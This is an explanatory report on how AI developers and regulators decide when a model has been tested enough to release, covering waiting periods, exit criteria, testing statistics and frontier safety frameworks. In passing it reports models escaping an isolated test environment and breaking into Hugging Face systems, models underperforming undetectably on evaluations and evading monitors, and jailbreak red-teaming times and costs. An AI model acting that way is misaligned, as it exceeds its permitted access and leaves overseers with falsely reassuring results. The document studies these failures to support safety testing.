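# Waiting periods and exit criteria for releasing AI models

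## What does it mean to call a model ready for release?

Companies that build large AI models test them before releasing them to the public. Testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. They also look for ways around the model's refusals and for behaviour its makers never intended. A tester can always try one more thing, so someone has to decide when the model has been tested enough.

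A developer or regulator can base a release rule on time ("test for 60 days") or on results ("release when these tests come back clean"). The two rules may lead to the same release date when the schedule is not under pressure, but they lead to different dates when a rival is about to launch or testers find a problem on the last day. It is an open question which rule does more to make a developer find and fix serious problems before release, and whether some mixture does better than either.

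### The path from training to release

Developers begin building a language model by pretraining a neural network on an enormous amount of text. They adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next piece of text well. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, decline some requests and work through long tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards the better attempts. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the checkpoint that testers examine may differ from the version the developer releases.

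There are two main kinds of testing. An evaluation is a repeatable test with a score, such as a set of hacking challenges. Red-teaming is less structured, with people, and increasingly other AI models, attacking the model or its protections as an adversary would. Both can begin before training finishes. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the research organisation METR, lists the usual times for evaluations as during training, before deployment and after deployment.

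OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Safeguards are measures, such as misuse classifiers, monitoring and security, that limit a model's misuse, theft or misbehaviour. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and trains its frontier models without an internet connection.

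Internal deployment means that a developer's own staff and systems use a model for purposes other than testing it. At OpenAI, this step gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Beforehand, the company tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how easily they can monitor it. Some of these tests look for one particular failure, such as bypassing a security restriction. Others replay records of past work from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to measure how the model tends to behave.

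A developer may next give limited access to a few selected partners. OpenAI reserves some advanced capabilities for vetted specialists through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber-defence and Rosalind for life sciences. Public release makes a model generally available to outside users. Before that, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI runs further evaluations and automated attacks, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews monitoring alerts from when staff were using the model. The company publishes results in a system card, which also includes summaries of outside assessors' work.

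OpenAI itself decides whether a model passes these gates. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The committee has some influence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" in court testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy campaign. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the decision on whether a model has reached a given level of danger reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", rather than a score alone. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, staff record why, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate their reasoning.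 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides for external review of its risk reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways a model can do damage well before its release: thieves can steal the weights, employees can misuse the model, and the model can pursue goals nobody intended while staff are using it, or even during training. METR also points out that training is harder to undo than release. A company can withdraw a model from its customers, but as long as the weights exist, someone can steal them.

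In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plan to release. Even the strictest rule about public release would not have applied to it.

Internal use is also where some faults first appear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. A wait before internal use therefore delays evidence about faults as well as causing inconvenience, and anyone who proposes one has to weigh that.

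### Days, results and hours of work

A *waiting period* is a rule that blocks a step until a stated amount of calendar time has passed, regardless of what people learn in the meantime. For example, a rule might forbid public release until 60 days after the final checkpoint exists. An *exit criterion* is a condition, set in advance, that someone must show has been met before a model moves to the next stage. For example, the final model might have to refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of requests for help with biological weapons.

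An *effort criterion* is an exit criterion that counts work, such as expert-hours or number of trials, instead of days or results. One example is "outside experts must spend 500 hours attacking the safeguards". Ten experts can put in 500 hours in a little over a week, while two would need about six weeks. The criterion sets how much testing people do, but not how long they take or what they find.

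A waiting period also differs from a *testing window*, the time from when testers get access to a model until their testing ends. If a developer gives testers the model on day 55 of a 60-day wait, and testing ends with the wait, the window is five days.

Real rules combine a waiting period with exit criteria, as in "at least 60 days and no unresolved severe finding". Without the waiting period, a model could meet this rule on the first morning, before anyone had looked for faults. Without the criterion, the developer could release on day 60 with a severe fault that testers had reported on day 55. If *W* is the length of the wait in days and *C* is the day on which the developer fixes the last severe fault, the earliest release day under the full rule is max(*W*, *C*). A fault that takes three weeks to fix from day 55 therefore pushes release to day 76. If the rule said "or" instead of "and",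 the earliest release day would be min(*W*, *C*), and 60 days would be the longest required wait instead of the shortest.

The effect of a review deadline also depends on its *default on expiry*, which is what happens if the regulator reaches no decision in time. Either the developer may release the model, or the model stays blocked. If a 60-day review defaults to release, the deadline protects the developer from a slow regulator but doesn't guarantee that anyone learned anything about the model in that time.

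Developers' own policies rest mainly on criteria. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out this approach in 2023, with developers specifying thresholds beforehand, committing to particular protections at each, and being ready to pause development or deployment if those protections are missing. A *safety case* is a more demanding form of evidence, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

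### How long, which step, and from when

People arguing about pauses and release rules often confuse three questions: how long the block lasts (or what ends it), which step it blocks, and when the waiting period starts. Two companies' decisions in 2026 show how easily the first question becomes unclear.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment". That requirement for more evidence is a loose criterion, since OpenAI attached no test or score to it in the announcement. The two-week pause resembles a waiting period, but it may simply have lasted as long as the work required. OpenAI reported it after the fact, as time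 its engineers had spent hardening and attacking their research environments and extending their monitoring.

Anthropic's decision also combines a standard with a waiting period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the industry to slow down. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models and had therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks". The standard is the reason for the delay, and six weeks is its minimum length, the only part of the decision that can be checked by date.

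Both companies were blocking training. A delay to pretraining may push back the eventual release, but it does not by itself give testers more time with the finished model. Frameworks also differ on which step to halt. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI had only deployment conditions, while Magic and NVIDIA had only development conditions. OpenAI's rules depend on severity. OpenAI does not deploy a model at its High threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, the same requirement applies during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy the model.

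The end of a waiting period can shift by months depending on which event starts the clock. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining on 1 March, has its final checkpoint on 20 May and gives testers access on 1 June. A 60-day wait counted from the end of pretraining ends on 30 April, before the version customers will get exists. Counted from the final checkpoint it ends on 19 July, and from the testers' first access on 31 July. Whoever drafts the rule also has to decide whether the clock restarts when the developer retrains the model to fix something, because the testers' results then describe an earlier checkpoint. Exit criteria need no starting date, but they raise a similar problem because a result only counts for the checkpoint and safeguards that were tested.

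### Six months, or until there is consensus

Two public appeals from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, illustrate the difference between the two framings. Both concerned the development of AI systems, not their release.

The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), which drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That wording covers all three questions: the pause would last at least six months, apply to training above a stated level, and start immediately. The signatories also wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

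The "pause letter" also contains criteria. Its signatories wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. They wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But they did not make the end of the pause depend on meeting these criteria. They called for a pause of "at least" six months, which allows for a longer one, without specifying who would extend it or on what grounds if the protocols were not ready.

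Critics of the letter objected to the length of the pause and its starting date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, declined to sign and wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve it". Three years later, Ball (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei considers the letter premature, because the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, or deceive and manipulate people. He compared studying alignment risks in them to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. If he is right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have produced much less knowledge than one in 2026, and a fixed duration does not account for that difference.

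The second appeal, launched on 22 October 2025, sets no duration. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in force until there was "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control. The scope of the prohibition is slightly unclear, because the statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the accompanying press release uses "most".

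Signatories disagree about what kind of demand the statement makes. One of them, writing in Asia Times, contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023 and described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) includes a comment from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who also signed, denying that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A criterion that nobody expects developers to meet soon works as a ban for as long as they fail to meet it. Everyone could have agreed on when the six months in the 2023 letter were up, but this statement gives no measure of "broad" or "strong" and names nobody to judge either.

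## What does testing time buy, and how much is enough?

A waiting period is useful only for the work that people and machines do during it. A developer learns far more if experts attack the model continuously for 60 days than if nobody opens it for eight weeks and the testing is rushed through in the last few days. How much time is enough depends on how much work a given level of assurance takes, and on how much faster the developer can get that work done by spending more. For some kinds of testing, the developer can work this out fairly exactly.

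### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose testers give a model *n* tasks and see no failures. They can't conclude that the failure rate is zero, but they can rule out high rates. If the model fails each task with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

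(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 3/*n* or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%.

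Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes 3 million trials without a failure. A developer that runs 100,000 trials a day needs 30 days, while one that runs 3 million a day gets the same evidence in one day. For this kind of test, a 30-day waiting period is an indirect way to require 3 million trials, and it works only if the developer keeps running 100,000 a day.

The test is also strict. A model that fails once in 10 million tasks, a tenth of the rate the standard allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials in total to make the same claim. If the developer retrains the model to remove the failure, the testers have to start the count again.

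Published tests give an idea of the failure rates that developers can measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the last reply again, and used an automated grader to label the results. A failure this rare has an 8% chance of appearing in 1,000 replayed turns, and testers would need about 35,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 18,000, a limit still far above one in a million.

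The bound holds only if the trials are independent, and it is easier to produce more prompts than to make them really different. If a tester makes 3 million prompts by rewording each of 3,000 originals a thousand times, and the rewordings of each original nearly always succeed or fail together, the sample is closer to 3,000 trials and the bound is closer to one in 1,000.

The grader's accuracy also matters. If it catches only half of the failures, a clean result bounds the failure rate at 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so the developer needs 6 million trials instead of 3 million for the same bound. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 will also produce about 300 false alarms in 3 million trials, which people then have to review. OpenAI cautions that its automated labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours, which are the ones that need the most trials.

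Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of input in the test. A test of three million ordinary requests gives a bound for ordinary users, but not for an attacker, who doesn't pick requests at random and will repeat the one that works.

### Failures too rare to test for

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear control systems faced these numbers long before AI developers did. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center worked through them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such software typically must have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours means one failure every 10 billion hours on average.

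The usual way to check reliability is to run copies of a system until something fails. With one copy, the expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years. Ten copies reduce it to 114,000 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system, so they considered the method hopeless at this level of reliability. The same arithmetic applies to any rule that counts flight hours.

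Copies of a language model are much easier to make than flight computers. In theory, 10 million copies running at once would complete a combined 10 billion hours in about six weeks. But someone would have to supply them with realistic and varied work and decide whether each result was acceptable. Similarly, Butler and Finelli noted that a test of conventional software often takes much longer than the program needs to run, because testers must also check whether each answer is correct.

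They did find a case where machines help a great deal. The expected test time is roughly *RKt*/*P*, where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is how often the system receives inputs in real use, *t* is the mission length and *P* is the acceptable probability of failure. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing can't run much faster than real use. A system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test could demonstrate the same reliability in 1.32 years, and one that receives an input a month would take 16 days. The calendar time therefore depends heavily on how much faster than real use the test can run. Speeding up tests this way is easy for a chatbot's short answers but not for an agent that spends days on one task.

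Testers can also try to predict when software will be good enough by extrapolating from how its failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix, on 0.26% after the third and on 0.077% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Each bug is rarer than the one before it, so most of the bugs that testing will ever find turn up in the early weeks.

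A developer also can't get around the problem by combining several protections and multiplying their failure rates, because the protections may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered systems in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate of joint failures were one in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show none, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and saw far more joint failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently.

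Testers have to attack the complete system to find out how strong an AI model's safeguards are, because testing each layer separately can make them look stronger than they are. GPT-5.6 has refusal training, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, and monitors that scan its output. Suppose the model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 100 and a monitor misses one in five. Only one in 500 would get through if these failures were independent, but an attacker looks for requests that defeat both layers, and on those requests the layers fail together.

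Statistical testing is still useful. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) demonstrates that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. A developer with a lot of computing power can demonstrate failure rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million. Whether those rates are low enough depends on how heavily the model is used and how harmful each failure is. At a billion requests a day, one failure per million is a thousand failures a day, which might be tolerable if the failures are rude replies but would be a disaster if they are working bomb designs.

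### What more machines cannot speed up

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests. The search would take about 29 days on 1,000 chips and about three days on 10,000. If a rule required a month of automated searching, the amount of searching done would therefore depend on how many chips the developer used, and a rich developer could do in a few days what would take a smaller one a month.

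Expert red-teaming is harder to speed up. Four private organisations attacked the same model's safeguards over more than a month, and OpenAI changed the safeguards in response to what they found. Hiring twice as many experts may halve the time if enough good ones exist, but newcomers have to learn how the model and its safeguards work. OpenAI prefers to work with teams it has used for several launches because they don't start from scratch each time.

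Testers also need time to get the best out of a model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, describes two weeks spent improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. This raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The best scaffold also needed only 13% as much text as the ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate, so at that level of performance the two weeks of work helped more than a sevenfold increase in computing would have. A developer that skipped this work would have underestimated the model's ability to do harm.

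Testers have to find a fault before engineers can fix it, and the fix has to exist before anyone can test it. The best automated jailbreak against GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10.0% of a set of hacking tasks in OpenAI's first round of attacks and on none after the company added protections. This is good evidence that the protections stop that attack, but much weaker evidence that they would stop the next one. Human testers at the UK institute found new universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round and expected more testing to find similar ones. If each round of finding, fixing and retesting takes five days, six rounds take 30 days, however many machines are available.

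Short tests can miss faults that take a long time to appear, as OpenAI learned from its long-running model. If a failure appears only in the third week of a task, running the task on a thousand machines can produce more examples of the failure, but it can't make the failure appear sooner. Faster chips help a little, as long as the model isn't waiting for people, experiments or other software. Checking a fix then takes another three-week run.

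A developer's minimum testing time is therefore roughly *S* + *W*/*m*, where *S* is the time needed for work that must be done in sequence, *W* is the work that machines can share, and *m* is the number of machines. A model that needs 3,000 machine-days of automated tests and 21 days of sequential work would take 51 days to test with 100 machines and 24 days with 1,000. Adding more machines could never bring the total below 21 days. This sequential work is the best argument for putting a number of days in a release rule, because a developer can skip it but can't shorten it by spending more money.

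### Converting days into results

The rule of three deals with failures that happen at random during use. Many of the worst flaws, however, are either present in a model or absent, and testers may or may not find them. Suppose that before testing starts, there is a 10% chance that a model has such a flaw, and that testers find the flaw, if it exists, at a rate of 0.3 a week. The chance of missing an existing flaw for *t* weeks is then e^(−0.3*t*).

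A clean result after *t* weeks can come about in two ways. Either the flaw exists and the testers missed it, with probability 0.1 × e^(−0.3*t*), or there is no flaw, with probability 0.9. The chance that a flaw remains after clean testing is the first of these divided by the sum of both:

0.1e^(−0.3*t*) / (0.1e^(−0.3*t*) + 0.9)

If testing finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls from 10% to 7.6% after one week, 3.2% after four weeks, and about 1% after eight. If the developer halves the testing effort, the detection rate falls to 0.15 a week, and the chance after eight weeks is 3.2%, the same as after four weeks at full effort. If the tests can't detect the flaw at all, the chance stays at 10% however long they run.

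| Weeks of clean testing | Full effort | Half effort | Even chance that the tests can detect the flaw | Tests cannot detect the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 10% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 3.2% | 5.7% | 10% |

The fourth column is probably the most realistic for a new kind of model. The developer doesn't know whether its tests can find the flaw, and puts the chance at 50%. Extra weeks of testing help at first, but the remaining chance of a flaw never falls below 5.3%, because half of the original 10% came from flaws the tests can't detect. Once the chance is close to that limit, the developer would do better to invent a different test than to run the old one for longer.

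The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to, subtly enough to be hard to detect, although it had seen no model do so spontaneously. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. If a model ever did this without being prompted, running the same evaluations for another month would keep producing falsely reassuring scores.

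In the example, durations and criteria are easy to convert into each other. If full effort means 100 expert-hours a week, then "test for eight weeks", "spend 800 expert-hours" and "reduce the chance of a remaining flaw to 1%" all require the same amount of testing. If the developer doubles its team with equally good experts, the first rule still requires eight weeks, while the other two allow release after four. If the developer instead halves its team, the first rule still allows release after eight weeks, with three times the risk of a remaining flaw.

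To convert days into hours of testing, you need to know how many hours the team works per day. To convert those hours into a level of risk, you also need to know how likely an hour of work is to find a flaw, and whether the testers are capable of finding it at all. A developer usually knows the team's daily hours but has to guess the rest, while a regulator outside the company may not even know the daily hours. The 800-hour effort criterion is therefore a compromise. A developer can't meet it just by letting days pass with a tiny team, but can still meet it with 800 hours of useless testing.

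### Expert-hours as a measure

Recording how long experts take to break a model's safeguards is one way to replace the guesses with evidence. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack on the earlier system. Breaking the later one required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

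More recent figures are for hacking requests, which the institute found easier to unlock than biological ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. For GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI reported only that the institute's jailbreaks were "often developed within hours".

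These hours measure the effort needed for a successful attack, while the 800 hours in the example above are the amount of testing that a rule requires. If experts break the safeguards six hours into a 500-hour campaign, the other 494 hours are useful mainly if the developer repairs the safeguards and lets the experts try again.

A single time is also rough evidence. If breaks arrive at a constant rate, as in the example, one success after seven hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time of about two to 280 hours. The time also depends on the attackers' skill and what they can see. For GPT-5.6, the institute had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of its safety monitor and instant feedback from its classifiers. Ordinary attackers have none of these, and the institute expected a novice to take far longer than the seven hours its experts needed. A figure of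 "six hours" therefore means little without the type of request and the attackers' skill and access.

FAR.AI, a research organisation, expresses a similar measure in money. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to pay for a reliable jailbreak. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Using money puts human and machine effort on one scale, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the attacking.

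### Calendar time and information time

In *Group sequential procedures*, Lan and DeMets (1989) distinguish a clinical trial's calendar time, the days elapsed, from its information time, the proportion of planned patients or events already observed. If researchers expect 400 deaths by the end of a trial and have observed 100, the trial is a quarter of the way through in information time, however many days have passed.

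They developed the idea after a large trial of propranolol, a beta blocker, in 3,837 people who had had heart attacks. According to DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, a monitoring board planned to look at the results seven times and used a statistical boundary to judge whether the evidence was strong enough to stop. At the sixth look the test statistic was 2.82, above the limit of 2.23, and after long discussion the board ended the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the boundary assumed an equal number of deaths between looks, while the board had met on a calendar schedule. Simulations suggested that this usually made little difference with the boundary the board had used, but the statisticians wanted a method that didn't require equal numbers of deaths between looks.

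Each look at the results is another chance to be misled by luck, and so is each new test when a developer keeps testing until it gets the answer it wants. A model whose true failure rate is one in a million tasks has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 3 million tasks without a failure. If its developer can run the test up to five times, with new tasks each time, and release the model after the first clean result, the chance of passing rises to 23%.

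Lan and DeMets proposed giving the whole trial a fixed allowance for false alarms, say 5%, and deciding in advance how quickly to use it as information arrives. One common schedule uses only about 0.6 percentage points by the time half of the information is in, which makes it hard to stop early on a fluke, while another uses about 3.1 points by then. Researchers can look at the data on any date, because what they may conclude depends on how much evidence they have. DeMets and Lan report that the board of a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeat stopped it after less than 10% of the expected events because the drugs were causing unexpected harm.

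Testers of AI models could keep the same kind of account. Suppose a plan calls for 500 expert-hours in a 60-day window, and the experts have completed 100 by day 30. Half the time has passed, but only a fifth of the work is done. If that pace continued, everyone at a release meeting on day 60 could see that the testing was unfinished.

Even in medicine, information can only partly replace time. The propranolol board was satisfied that the drug worked for three years, but because the trial stopped early, it could not show whether patients should take the drug for five. Recruiting more patients would not have answered that question, which required two more years of follow-up. Similarly, testers can only learn how a model behaves near the end of a long run by letting it run that long.

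### When is another week not worth it?

Testing can always continue, so a developer eventually has to decide that another week of it would find too little to justify the time. Software engineers have studied this decision since Okumoto and Goel first treated the release date as a balance of costs and benefits. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) builds on their work but measures testing by effort, such as computer time, the number of test cases or the number of people.

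Two of their data sets show why they made that change. In the first, engineers tested a large database program for 19 weeks and removed 328 of the 358 faults that eventually came to light (92%). In the second, nine programmers tested a military command system for 21 weeks and removed 136 of the 188 that eventually came to light (72%). The programs were very different, so the figures don't show which team was better, but they do suggest that "about 20 weeks" is a poor description of how thoroughly someone has tested software.

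In the basic model, the number of faults that testers find in a week is proportional to the number remaining. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults and testers find them at a rate of 20% of the remaining faults per week, or 20 a week at first. Fixing a fault costs 1 unit during testing and 10 after release, and a week of testing costs 30. Finding a fault before release therefore saves 9 units, and at week *T* further testing saves 9 × 20 × e^(−0.2*T*) units a week. After about nine weeks, this saving falls to 30, the weekly cost of testing, so total cost is lowest if the program is released then.

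If a fault after release costs 100 units instead of 10, the best release date moves from about nine weeks to about 21. The extra testing takes 12 weeks because testers find the last few faults slowly. For AI models, the result depends mostly on whose costs the developer counts. A company that counts its own repair bills but not the damage to everyone else will find that nine weeks is enough.

Huang and Lyu explain that the simplest version of the model also assumes engineers fix every fault immediately, perfectly, and without creating new ones. That is optimistic for ordinary software and more so for a neural network, where retraining to remove one behaviour can change others. If each repair may introduce new faults, the last round of testing has to come after the last repair.

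## What makes an exit criterion work, and how does it fail?

A usable exit criterion, the standard for deciding what test results justify, has six parts: a claim about the model, a measurement that bears on the claim, a pass mark, a margin for error, someone to judge the result, and a consequence if the model fails. Developers' published policies have only some of these parts, and much of the trouble with these policies began with a part that was vague or missing.

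### The parts of a criterion

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, describes one way to test the claim that a model gives novices little help in making a biological weapon. Novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare the groups' success rates. The model might pass if it raises the success rate by less than 20 percentage points.

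Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed without the model and 15 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate is 10 points higher with the model, which is below the 20-point threshold. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the trial hasn't ruled out a rise of more than 20. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points, which would rule out a rise that large.

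The wording of the rule therefore matters a lot. If the measured rise only has to be below 20 points, a model whose true rise is 25 points has nearly a 30% chance of passing the small trial by luck. If the trial instead has to rule out a rise of 20 points, passing is harder with a small trial, so the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger one.

The margin also has to cover what happens after the test, because users find better ways to draw out a model's abilities and developers keep improving the model. Under Anthropic's original policy, tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms) to reach a danger threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, reproduced in its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain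 to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

Whoever judges whether a model meets the criterion has to be able to block its release, and the developer has to decide beforehand what happens if the model fails. If a failed test leads only to a meeting about what to do next, those attending will choose a standard under pressure from the release date.

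### Where three frameworks set a mark

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in version 3.4 of July 2026, comes closest to setting a numerical threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and the trend points to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

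The threshold's arithmetic is clear, but applying it requires estimating how fast AI is progressing and how much of that progress is due to AI. Anthropic clarified in July that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress from slowing. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A model crosses the threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, and Anthropic does not quantify "significantly". It recommends that every developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous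 anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve it.

One of Anthropic's own goals is easier to check. It wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and it could track how the two compare.

When a model fails an exit criterion, what happens next depends on other companies. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model (one past the automated-research threshold) if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety. If several companies are level and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but nobody could hold the company to that statement of intent.

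OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Critical threshold for self-improvement is quantitative. A model reaches it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping this up for several months. The High threshold for biology instead uses a fixed baseline, comparing the help a novice gets from the model with what the tools of 2021 could provide, but whether that help is "meaningful" is a matter of judgement.

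Above these thresholds, OpenAI has to decide whether its safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could satisfy this wording with either weak or very strong evidence.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has a similar structure. A model reaches the critical level for automated research if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. To leave a margin, the company runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Its security recommendations use a scale from RAND, a research institute, that ranks protections for model weights by the kind of attacker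 they could resist. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company's governance body must find the safety case adequate before external release, but the company has not published a number for "adequate" either.

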